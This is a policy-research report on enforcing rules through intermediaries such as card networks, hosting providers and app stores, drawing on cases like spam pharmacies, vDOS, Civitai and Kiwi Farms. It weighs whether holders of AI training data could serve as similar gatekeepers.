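# Data gatekeepers in AI governance, and the record of enforcement through payment networks, hosts and app stores

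## Enforcing rules through intermediaries, and the proposal to do it with AI's data

In the study of law enforcement, a gatekeeper is a private firm that can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing its service or data. Accountants and banks have long had this role. Since the 1990s, governments and campaigners have also pressed internet firms into it. Card networks can cut off a website's income, hosting companies can take the site offline, and app stores can remove a program from sale. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the word more narrowly, for large platforms that the European Commission designates.) Some researchers now propose the same method for artificial intelligence. Their gatekeepers would be data holders, the organisations that control access to data AI developers want: publishers, online platforms, scientific databases, and vendors that make training data to order.

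Enforcement through intermediaries depends on a chokepoint, a service that many actors need and few firms supply, so that withdrawing it can stop an activity. Card payment nearly fits this definition. Training data fits less clearly, because it comes in many kinds from many sources, and much of it costs almost nothing to copy.

### Why a regulator turns to a third party

When an online casino abroad takes bets from Americans, US police cannot easily arrest its owners, and the owners can ignore a fine. But their customers pay by card, and the card networks do business in the United States, so the US internet gambling law places liability on payment firms. MacCarthy (2010), in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, describes the general pattern, in which internet intermediaries are often global companies but have local operations that a government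 can control. MacCarthy, who had been a senior policy executive at Visa, wrote with some confidence that payment firms can control specific illegal activities online.

The alternative to enforcing rules through intermediaries is to threaten wrongdoers directly with tougher penalties. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) gives an example of how that can fail. The No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 let US prosecutors charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works over networks, even if they made no money from it. No matching investment in enforcement followed, and copying did not fall back to its level before the networks existed.

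Mann and Seth Belzley argued in their 2005 article *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* that the internet had strengthened the case for enforcing rules through intermediaries. It made the firm behind a large class of transactions easier to identify, and made users cheaper for that firm to monitor but more anonymous to everyone else. The intermediary therefore often becomes the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. MacCarthy thought this reason was insufficient on its own, and that a legislature should also ask whether the market has failed, what the duty costs, what it achieves, and whether the burden falls fairly.

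The theory behind all of this is older than the commercial internet. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, wrote about accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. It makes sense, in Kraakman's account, under four conditions, which Zittrain quotes:

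- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
- Private firms lack an adequate incentive of their own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. Online, the most common such harm is overblocking, in which intermediaries refuse lawful customers or uses along with unlawful ones. Rory Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* argues that enforcement through intermediaries helps regulators who are short of resources, but that a badly designed version has a political drawback, because it gives private firms broad authority for which they answer to nobody.

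Most schemes succeed or fail on reliability. An actor who loses one supplier looks for another, and the outcome depends on two quantities. Replacement cost is the money and time the actor needs to obtain an equivalent, and researchers have measured it best for payment networks. Displacement is the movement of the blocked activity to another supplier, place or method. Mann and Belzley expected pressure on payment firms to work well because that market is highly concentrated and an illicit seller has few alternatives. They expected much less where people could trade files directly with one another. Zittrain's account of Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, supports this expectation. The company's defeat had no practical effect on the distribution or use of that kind of software, and the newest file-sharing systems often had no central service to shut down.

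From here on, this report applies the same four conditions to data holders, and two of them, incentives and reliability, already give uneven answers. A newspaper that wants AI companies to pay for its archive has its own reasons to refuse them, so a legal duty to refuse would add little. A data vendor earns money on every sale, so it has an incentive to supply them, which is the situation Kraakman had in mind. Reliability is harder to judge because some data is like a music file, which anyone with a copy can pass on, and some is more like a service that a customer must keep buying. The kind a developer needs depends on the stage of its work.

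### How developers use data

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. The developer assembles an enormous body of text, much of it collected by crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on "scaling laws", which finds that performance depends strongly on the amount of data and computation and the number of parameters.

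Once pre-training ends, the developer no longer needs the text to run the model, and some of the text stays inside it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites two experiments in which researchers extracted memorised training data, from GPT-2 in 2021 and from a deployed version of ChatGPT in 2023. A publisher that withdraws its archive after the training run can affect the next model, but the current one has already been trained on it.

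Fine-tuning is later training on smaller, chosen datasets to strengthen a skill or manner that pre-training left weak. The data may be worked answers by experts or records from one field of medicine. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a newer kind, the training environment, which consists of software in which an AI agent acts, a set of tasks, and verifiers that check whether the agent completed each task. The agent practises, and training strengthens whatever led to success. People have to build these environments. For one suite, designed for evaluation, the vendor Mercor brought together 256 professionals, averaging nearly 13 years' experience, who spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software. This material had to be commissioned because it did not already exist on the web for a crawler to collect.

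Retrieval happens after training. When a user asks a question, the system looks up documents and places them in the model's input along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) expects agents to depend on retrieval, querying public datasets and web pages to verify claims while they work.

These differences determine how long a data holder's leverage lasts. The commentator guywj argues in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* that pre-training puts a seller in the worst position, because the bargaining power is gone when the run ends. Developers return from time to time for fine-tuning data, though a good enough base model may need less of it. With retrieval, the developer depends on the holder at every query. A holder can sometimes arrange a similar dependence for training, and guywj's best example is Ukraine, which lets American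 AI partners train on millions of drone combat videos without handing over the files. Old footage becomes less useful as the war goes on, so the partners have to return, and a single centre in the defence ministry can change the terms or end access.

That reasoning is right about the incentives but barely accounts for substitutes. A news service that an AI system consults a million times a day has no leverage over the developer if ten other services carry the same facts.

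### The frontier data governance proposal

Jason Hausenloy, Duncan McClements and Madhavendra Thakur made the fullest proposal for using data in this way in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (December 2024). Earlier work on data policy had mostly dealt with how data can harm consumers and creators, through privacy breaches, copyright infringement or bias. Hausenloy and colleagues asked what a government could do about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, if it had control over data. They define "frontier data governance" as using data to monitor and reduce the risks of these models, particularly as the models grow and acquire specific dangerous capabilities.

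Part of the case for this proposal is that the usual measure of a model's power is weak. Regulators have tended to identify powerful models by the computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order used 10^26. Gupta and colleagues object that a small model with sufficiently specific data can equal a large one. They compare two systems on a standard test of outlining objects in pictures. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the systems differ in design as well as in data and the task is narrow. It does support the modest claim that size alone is a poor guide to what a model can do in a specialised field, including some fields that worry governments.

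The proposal assigns duties along the data supply chain to the producers who create data, the collectors who gather it into datasets, the vendors who sell it, and the developers who train on it. The version listed by the NeurIPS conference identifies sixteen mechanisms and focuses on five: canary tokens, filtering, dataset reporting, dataset security, and customer identification by vendors. It concedes that data is hard to control because it is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise.

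Only customer identification requires a data holder to turn anyone away. Under such a "know-your-customer" rule, a term from banking, a vendor must establish who a buyer is before selling. Dagher has since developed a US version that would bar vendors from selling directly to Chinese AI developers on a government list. Before selling to anyone else, the vendor would have to establish the buyer's ownership and ask what the buyer intends to train with the data. A vendor that disregarded clear signs of trouble could be held liable. The rule would not cover datasets open to the general public.

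Kraakman, as Zittrain summarises him, distinguishes between a "bouncer", who refuses people who fail a simple test, a "chaperone", who watches and influences a client through a long relationship, and a "whistleblower", who alerts the authorities. A data vendor that checks a buyer's name against a list is acting as a bouncer. Judging what the buyer will do with a dataset is closer to chaperoning, and costs more. Dagher thinks the cost is manageable because a vendor has a handful of well-known customers, whereas an AI company has millions.

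The other mechanisms work without a refusal. A canary token is a distinctive string that a producer plants in its data. If a model later reproduces the string, the producer has evidence that the developer trained on that data, but the training is already over. Filtering removes malicious content from datasets before training, and is mainly the job of the developer, who already has the data by then. Reporting obliges developers and vendors to disclose what is in their datasets. The law already goes some way towards this. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and that China requires training data to come from lawful sources. Dataset security protects stored data, and the programs that generate it, against theft. It supports a refusal by making it harder to steal data that a vendor won't supply,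 but it also applies to developers who have refused nobody.

So most of the package is ordinary regulation of developers. Filtering may prove more useful than any refusal, but a filtering rule binds only developers whom the regulator can already reach, and the reason for enlisting a third party was that the regulator could not reach the wrongdoer. A rule for American vendors can affect a laboratory in Beijing, which an American filtering rule cannot do directly.

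### Three aims, and what counts as success

People who want data holders to act as gatekeepers have at least three aims. Some want to protect creators and private individuals, some want to keep dangerous capabilities out of AI models, and some want to slow AI development as a whole or attach conditions to it. A data holder's refusal to provide data can achieve one of these aims and do nothing for another.

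A novelist who does not want a model trained on her books succeeds if they stay out of the training data, even if the developer trains on other novels and the model turns out just as well. She fails if the developer uses a pirated copy of her books instead. If she would rather be paid than keep her books out, substitutes matter because they lower the price she can ask. Consent to training does not necessarily bring control over the resulting model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) separates permission to train from that control, which includes who may adapt, distribute or withdraw the model. It points out that under EU data protection law, a community could agree to training and then have no meaningful say over the model, provided nobody can identify personal data from it.

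Preventing a dangerous capability is a stricter test. If the aim is to stop a model from learning, for example, how to make a pathogen more harmful, a data holder's refusal fails if the developer gets equivalent data elsewhere, whether from one careless holder or from an old copy on a public server. But the relevant data may be small in volume, specialised and held by few institutions. Kraakman's reliability condition is easier to meet for one kind of laboratory measurement than for English prose.

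Slowing AI development or placing conditions on it requires control over a much wider range of material, or over some ingredient that developers cannot replace. Claims that data is scarce lend support to this idea. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on "peak data" and Elon Musk on the exhaustion of human data for training, and they describe platforms and copyright holders closing off access. But the scarcity of web text now has limited relevance because, according to Dagher, the frontier has moved to training environments built by vendors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that a voluntary agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind other developers. Data holders would help slow or condition development mainly if their refusal also constrained those developers.

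A partial result is still useful here, though it may not be when the aim is to keep one dangerous capability out of every model. Dagher does not expect to stop the flow of data to China and would settle for raising Beijing's costs. The countries guywj has in mind have no frontier laboratories of their own and would use data to bargain for access to the best models, so they need only be hard to do without. *The Conscience Fallacy* suggests pairing data rules with control of computing power, arguing that the computation for frontier training is detectable and excludable in a way that data is not. Computing records can show that someone trained a model, but not what data they trained it on.

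## Payment networks

A card payment looks like a deal between a customer and a shop, but at least five parties take part in it. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe the steps in the Visa and Mastercard networks:

1. The cardholder types a card number into the merchant's website.
2. The merchant sends the number and the price to its acquiring bank, the bank that receives card payments on the merchant's behalf.
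3. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card.
4. The issuing bank approves or declines. It can see which bank is asking, in which country, and a code for the merchant's line of business (5912 for a pharmacy).
5. After an approval the issuing bank sets the money aside, and about a day later it transfers the money to the acquiring bank.

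The issuing bank can decline a single sale at the fourth step, while the acquiring bank can stop all of a merchant's sales by closing the merchant's account. The card network has power over both banks because it writes the rules they accept when they join, fines them for breaches, and can expel them. The chain usually includes other companies too. Banks often leave the technical work to a payment processor, and many merchants sign up through a reseller and have little contact with the bank. Processors and resellers can also drop a merchant.

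An acquiring bank has its own reason to be careful about which merchants it accepts, because it has to pay if a cardholder disputes a charge months later and the merchant has vanished. Banks therefore treat some trades, including online pharmacies and pornography, as high-risk, and many refuse them entirely. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale in fees, while a high-risk merchant might pay 10% or more. Providers that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back another 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes and fines. A merchant that faces a complaint of criminality can lose all of the withheld money.

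### The banks behind spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), traced the spam business from email to delivered parcel to find where pressure would damage it most. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They visited the sites and picked out those selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They placed more than 100 orders and obtained records of which bank had received the money for 76 of them.

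Most spammers were advertisers working on commission. They sent customers to an "affiliate programme", a business that supplied the online shop, took the payment, arranged delivery and paid the spammer 30 to 50% of the sale. One programme could run many shops under different names, but with two exceptions, shops in the same programme used the same bank. The 76 purchases involved only 13 acquiring banks, and three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

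The 95% figure is weighted by spam volume, so a programme that advertised heavily but sold little would count for too much. The researchers also could not buy from every site, and assumed that a programme's other shops used the same bank as the shops they had bought from. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the result.

Banks were harder for spammers to replace than registrars or hosts because there were fewer alternatives. Although a single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, there were roughly 900 accredited registrars, and many domain names cost under $1 when bought in bulk. Hosting was even easier to replace, with thousands of companies available. Some specialised in ignoring complaints and charged as little as $30 a month. Spammers could also rent other people's hacked computers, at about $200 per thousand for Western machines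 and $5 to $10 per thousand for Asian ones.

A new merchant account took much longer to get because the bank, the card network and a processor all had to approve it, after checks that took days or weeks. Even among middlemen who lent merchants their own accounts, Levchenko and colleagues found none that would open one in less than five days. They kept making test purchases for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but nearly all of them moved to another bank on the original list, and only one new bank appeared.

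If other firms could easily supply a certain kind of data, three vendors that sell it to most AI developers today may have as little power over those developers as NauNet had over spammers.

### What a seller loses with its account

Levchenko and colleagues proposed judging an intervention by how much it costs to carry out and how much it damages the target's business. They defined the damage as a sum:

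damage = replacement cost + revenue lost while replacing

"Click Trajectories" could not put exact numbers on the cost of replacing a lost service or the revenue lost in the meantime, and relied on the gap between banking and everything else being too wide for the details to matter. In an invented example, a seller takes $1 million a month by card, and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days. After six months the bank is holding $600,000. It then closes the account and keeps the reserve, and the seller misses about $467,000 in sales during the two weeks it needs to find another bank, for a total loss of about $1.07 million. If a registrar suspends one of the seller's domain names instead, a replacement costs about a dollar and takes minutes.

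The sum overstates the damage a little, because a seller that makes no sales also pays no commission and ships no pills. The reserve is the more painful loss, since the seller has already delivered the goods that earned it. The amounts are realistic, as McCoy and colleagues report that the held-back money could exceed $1 million in many cases.

A seller can also reduce the damage in advance. If the same business splits its sales evenly between two banks, each holds $300,000 in reserve. If one bank closes the seller's account, the seller loses that reserve but can send all its customers to the other bank the same day. The loss falls from $1.07 million to about $300,000 plus the cost of keeping a second account. Some pharmacy programmes did this, including 33Drugs, which kept accounts at four banks. Another programme, Mailien, used one account at a time and could not take the researchers' orders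 whenever it was between accounts.

An AI developer that loses a data supplier has no such reserve to forfeit, and if it has a large stock of older data, it may be able to keep training while it looks for a substitute.

### Complaints to the card networks

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressing the acquiring banks directly would achieve much. Many of the banks were in countries such as Azerbaijan and Latvia, where selling the goods might not be illegal, and a seller could probably find a new bank faster than a campaigner could persuade the old one to act. They suggested that American issuing banks, the customers' banks, refuse certain kinds of online payment to any acquiring bank on a blacklist. A few undercover purchases would be enough to keep the list up to date. US issuers already did something similar with online gambling.

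Companies whose brands the sellers were counterfeiting took another route, through agreements with the card networks. A company bought a product sold under its brand from a suspect site and sent the evidence to the network. The network identified the acquiring bank that had taken the payment and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. In June 2011, Visa also classed pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

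McCoy's team, which included several of the people behind the spam study, was still buying from the sellers while this went on. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software, and 429 orders succeeded, through 30 acquiring banks. The team also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint, much faster than the earlier study had suggested. The banks were now answering to the card network, which could fine them, rather than to a foreign campaigner.

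Closing a merchant account does not necessarily stop the seller. To see whether sellers stopped, McCoy and colleagues checked, for every merchant account that had gone out of use, what happened when they next tried to buy from the same programme. Of these accounts, 185 had no known complaint against them and 48 had one.

| Next purchase from the same programme | Pharmaceuticals, no complaint | Pharmaceuticals, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | All, no complaint | All, complaint |
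|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 | 185 | 48 |

Overall, complaints hardly changed the chance that a seller would stop taking cards. Later purchases failed for 21% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. Complaints did make sellers change banks. About one seller in ten stayed at the same bank after a complaint, compared with more than one in three otherwise. Pharmaceutical sellers were no more likely to stop taking cards after complaints, and their failure rate was lower, at 13% compared with 18%. For software sellers, the failure rate doubled, from 18% to 38%.

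The software result depends on only six accounts out of sixteen, and the apparent benefit to pharmacies of a complaint depends on only four out of thirty-two. Every account in the table had already gone out of use, and working merchants rarely give up accounts voluntarily, so many of the 185 in the comparison group had probably closed under some other pressure, such as too many disputed charges or a nervous bank. The table therefore compares complaints with other reasons for losing an account, and a complaint must look considerably worse when compared with being left alone.

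What the sellers wrote fits the software figures. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold counterfeit software, and about any new account a programme found. That month OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this software) and reported a week later that all the programmes had closed. A Latvian bank that several programmes used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the sellers were short of banks before the complaints took full effect.

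Persistence worked because it made the merchant less attractive to the next bank. A bank that takes on a high-risk merchant accepts some risk in return for months of high fees. If it knows that a complaint will arrive within weeks of the first sale, it can expect a fine without those months of fees. McCoy and colleagues thought that even banks specialising in high-risk trade would turn such a client away. Covering the whole sector also mattered, because otherwise programmes could have borrowed the account of one that had not been targeted. Software sellers seem to have done this earlier in 2011, when many of them used the same accounts at one Latvian bank.

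The pharmacies were more numerous and made more money, and the complaints against them were patchy. PharmCash, a medium-sized programme, had one bank account in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011. It lost both accounts within two months and opened a new one at each of the same banks. After a second round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China. PharmCash kept selling, although each move probably cost it the reserve at the old bank.

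Sellers also learned to avoid complaints. Each complaint began with an undercover purchase, so some pharmacies started telephoning new customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. This kept out ordinary buyers as well as investigators, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Other sellers disguised their sales. Nearly 90% of pharmacy sales carried the correct business code at the start of the research, but by the last two months close to 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller was taking payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, two software programmes removed the complaining company's products, went on selling counterfeits of other companies' products, and kept their banks.

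### Customers who would not switch

A few sellers tried to do without cards. Some pharmacies that had lost their accounts took Western Union or bank transfers, and some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success. McCoy's team suggested that an alternative's success depended on how familiar it was to customers, how much trouble it caused them, and whether a competitor still took cards.

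Better evidence on this comes from vDOS, a "booter" service whose subscribers could have any website flooded with traffic until it went offline. In 2016 someone hacked vDOS, its operators were arrested, and researchers obtained its customer database. *Booted*, a 2017 study by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, found that vDOS had earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. Its customers had mostly paid through PayPal. According to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Following the Money Hobbled vDOS Attack-for-Hire Service*, McCoy and his students had posed as buyers at nearly two dozen booters during those two years to find out which PayPal accounts the booters used. PayPal then seized the accounts and the money in them.

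The payments news site PYMNTS quotes the researchers' figures for vDOS's monthly revenue, which had been rising and reached over $42,000 in the month before PayPal began to intervene in mid-2015. It had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month in the records. vDOS had meanwhile switched from regulated payment firms to Bitcoin, but *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, found that customers who had used the older payment methods were unlikely to follow.

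PayPal's action appears to have cut vDOS's income by about half, but that estimate compares its last month with its best one, which exaggerates the effect. vDOS earned $597,000 over two years, an average of about $25,000 a month, and its last month was a little below that. However, its revenue had been growing, and nobody knows how much it would have earned if PayPal had done nothing. vDOS was still selling attacks when the police arrived.

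Payment pressure also affects a seller's customers, an advantage that a refusal of data will often lack. vDOS was willing to use Bitcoin, but its thousands of customers were not, and a seller can do little about customers who abandon a purchase. When a publisher refuses its archive to an AI developer, only the developer has to adapt, and it has staff whose job is to find data elsewhere.

### Civitai

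Card payments have already been used to police AI. Civitai is a website where people can share image-generating models and spend an on-site currency, Buzz, to generate images themselves. *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, a May 2025 news report by 404 Media, describes it as a huge platform backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people were using the site to make sexual images of others without their consent.

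Civitai (2025) told its users in October of that year that its payment processors had ordered it in January to remove all "not safe for work" material or lose the ability to take payments. It made narrower changes instead, banning depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and stopping creators from earning money from the likenesses of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes were enough to start talks with processors that specialise in high-risk merchants, but the existing processor left anyway. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave users a few days' warning, but the processor withdrew a day early.

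Civitai said that nothing its users had done caused the decision, and that some payment firms regard generative AI as high-risk, especially where users can make sexual material, "even when it's legal and moderated". The processors' account is not on record, but it would probably differ. Civitai's explanation is believable because payment firms have applied similar pressure to lawful adult sites and games. However, its record on non-consensual images gives it a motive to deny that its users' conduct was the cause.

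Civitai expected to restore card payments within a month, but it took almost five. In the meantime it sold gift cards and experimented with cryptocurrency, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The drop was close to the one at vDOS and seems to have had the same cause, since the site still offered its images and many customers would not bother to pay in an unfamiliar way. Finding a willing processor was a bigger obstacle than cost. Civitai said it had spoken to every high-risk processor that would listen, and none would take the site as it was.

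Civitai regained card payments by turning a filtered version of its site, Civitai Green, into a separate platform in October 2025. The new platform had its own currency, which users could buy by card through the processor Stripe. The main site kept its sexual material but did not accept cards. Users who earned free credits could no longer spend them on sexual images, a change that Civitai attributed partly to the processors' requirements.

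The separation went further in April 2026, when the main address, civitai.com, became the safe-for-work site and all mature content moved to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, which is a competitor's advertisement and may be unreliable, says that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency. Both sites were running in November 2026. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of change logs, mentions members who pay by card and describes new models, competitions and a market for commissioned work, so the business has evidently survived.

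The processors asked Civitai to remove sexual content, and Civitai removed it only from the part of the business that takes cards. The two parts still share models. A model can have different descriptions on civitai.com and civitai.red, but according to Releasebot's copy of the log, it remains a single model with the same files and download count.

Fake nude images of real people are a narrower target, and pressure over them did have some effect. Civitai first stopped creators from earning money from real people's likenesses, then banned models designed to produce them. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site cited both payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The payment industry has not been consistent about such images. 404 Media has accused Stripe of forbidding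 sex work while profiting from non-consensual pornography. The complaint system that closed the software sellers' accounts would not have helped the people in the pictures much either. It relied on companies with a trademark to defend and the money to make test purchases month after month, which a woman who finds her face on a naked body does not have.

Tensor.Art, the most obvious place for Civitai's users to go, also restricted pornography and models of celebrities, which it said was temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that makers of these models were running out of easy places to host them. This resembles the campaign against counterfeit software, in that the next supplier faces the same pressure as the last. But the models are files, and moving a file is much easier than opening a bank account. 404 Media found 5,000 models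 of real people on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, including some re-uploaded after being deleted from Civitai. Another site, Civarchive, catalogues models that Civitai has removed and directs visitors to copies elsewhere. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on a home computer and make as many images as they like without paying, so the card companies have no sale to block.

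## Hosting providers and app stores

Payment pressure works on people with something to sell, but Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment, has little. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal all cut it off in 2016, and *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that this made no difference to its overall activity. To stop such a site, its opponents have to target the services that keep it online.

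A website needs several kinds of service provider. A web host runs the computers that store the site and send out its pages. A registrar rents the domain name to the site's owner. A content delivery network sits between the site and its visitors, where it speeds up delivery and filters traffic. Internet carriers move the traffic between networks.

A site owner with a recent backup can move the site to another host within hours. A forum can buy a new domain name as cheaply as the spammers did, but visitors have to find it. A content delivery network is harder to replace if the site has enemies, because it hides the address of the host's computers and absorbs the floods of traffic that attackers send. Without that protection, anyone who can pay a booter like vDOS can take the site down.

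An app also depends on an app store, where users find, install and update it. An app removed from the store keeps its servers and its name, but users can no longer install it from there, and most iPhones have no other way to install apps. Its maker can offer a website instead if the service works in a browser.

### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

In August 2022 a member of the forum Kiwi Farms falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murder and was planning to kill again. The report was meant to send armed police to her home, and it did. Harassers then published her personal details and threatened her and her family. On 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare, the content delivery network that had protected the forum for years, drop it as a customer.

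Vu and colleagues were already collecting posts from extremist forums, so they could measure what happened next. They had over 14.7 million posts, with 10.1 million from Kiwi Farms, going back to 2013, and 4.6 million from its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They added 525,000 messages from Kiwi Farms' Telegram channels, estimates of visits to its six main web addresses, Google search trends, and 11,076 tweets from the campaign.

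Cloudflare at first kept serving the forum, and wrote in a policy published on 31 August that it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. Three days later it dropped the forum, citing an "immediate threat to human life" and saying that the police could not move fast enough. Other firms then dropped the forum too.

| Date in 2022 | Firm | Service it withdrew | What happened to the forum |
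|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Content delivery and protection from attacks | Stayed up at a Russian address, with about 20% less activity |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor | Protection from attacks | Lost the Russian address and moved between others |
| 15 September | DiamWall | Protection from attacks | All addresses down by 18 September; back on 27 September |
| 23 October | Zayo | Carriage of internet traffic | Down again; back on 30 October |

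Zayo is one of about 15 "Tier-1" carriers, the largest networks on the internet. Three others, Lumen, Arelion and GTT, also blocked the forum at times. Vu and colleagues thought this was probably the industry's most extensive effort ever against a single site. It silenced the forum for two periods of about a week each.

By the end of 2022, activity on Kiwi Farms had stabilized at about half its former level, measured by posts, threads, active users and traffic. Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, along with half of the core members (the most active 9%, who had written 80% of the posts). Those two figures probably exaggerate the damage, because they cover all 57,589 people who had posted in the nearly ten years before the disruption, and many of them must have left long before 2022. The halving of daily activity is a better measure.

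While the forum was down, its members talked on Telegram. At times in early October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried far more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Members went back as soon as the forum reopened, and few seem to have moved to Lolcow Farm, though its posters are anonymous, so this is uncertain. The publicity also attracted newcomers. Worldwide searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and nearly 1,500 people joined in the following months. For about their first two weeks, an automated scoring tool rated their posts at least twice as toxic as usual.

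These findings do not show how much harassment the campaign prevented. The researchers had no police reports or complaints from victims, and halving the number of posts does not necessarily halve the harm, especially since the people who stayed were the most committed.

### Why the forum came back

Vu and colleagues attribute much of the forum's survival to the man who runs it. He controlled the forum's software and data, so he could restore it elsewhere. When no firm would protect the site from attacks, he and his helpers built a filter from open-source software. They changed hosts, routed traffic through other carriers, and eventually ran the forum from 1776 Solutions, a hosting company he had founded.

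His opponents did not persist as long as he did. Their campaign reached nearly 900 tweets on 25 August, fell below 100 a day within a few weeks, and had almost stopped two weeks after that. The activist who began it tweeted that Kiwi Farms was dead and she was moving on to the next campaign. When the forum returned, hardly anyone was still pressing its new suppliers to drop it. By contrast, the software company that drove counterfeiters out of the card networks had kept complaining for months.

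Enforcement also had less effect on Kiwi Farms because, unlike the pharmacies, the site had no bank reserve to forfeit. Each refusal drove away visitors and took up its operator's time, but he evidently had plenty of time.

The study's main conclusion is that cutting off services one by one is unlikely to work unless someone can also arrest, restrain or wear out the people who maintain the site. Arrest was probably not an option here, because the operator had publicly condemned the crimes that members committed. Vu and colleagues expected courts to do worse than the companies had. A regulator would have to see where the site had moved, return to a judge and serve an order on the next supplier, so each step would take months instead of hours.

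The British regulator Ofcom has since had trouble collecting even simple fines. According to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, companies had paid only two of its eleven fines under the Online Safety Act by October 2026. Four of the offending sites had blocked British visitors, and three were running as before. Ofcom imposed those fines on the sites themselves, so they do not show whether orders against suppliers would work, but they do explain why a regulator would want to try such orders.

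Calling the campaign a failure is a little harsh. Vu and colleagues accept that halving the forum's activity might count as success if the aim was only to hurt it. The forum also spent much of mid-2023 on the dark web, which visitors need special software to reach. But the campaigners had asked for the forum to disappear, and a few thousand determined people kept it going.

### Who decides what a phone can install

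People can still reach a banned website if it moves to a new address. They have less freedom to install a banned app, because the maker of a phone's operating system decides what software the phone will run. An iPhone opens an app only if it has a digital signature that Apple has authorised. When Apple removes an app from its store, installed copies usually keep working, but they get no updates and nobody new can install the app.

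In most countries, ordinary iPhone owners can get apps only from Apple's store. Competition laws have forced Apple to allow other stores in the European Union since March 2024 and in Japan since December 2025. Even there, Apple checks and signs each app before a rival store can offer it. This check is narrower than the one for Apple's own store and focuses on fraud and malicious software, but it still lets Apple block apps that it does not sell.

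Google's Android has always let people install apps from outside its Play Store, a practice called sideloading. If Google removed an app from the store, the developer could still offer the file on a website, and the main loss was convenience. But under rules set out in Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*, an app on any certified Android device must come from a developer whose identity Google has verified. Google set the start for September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027.

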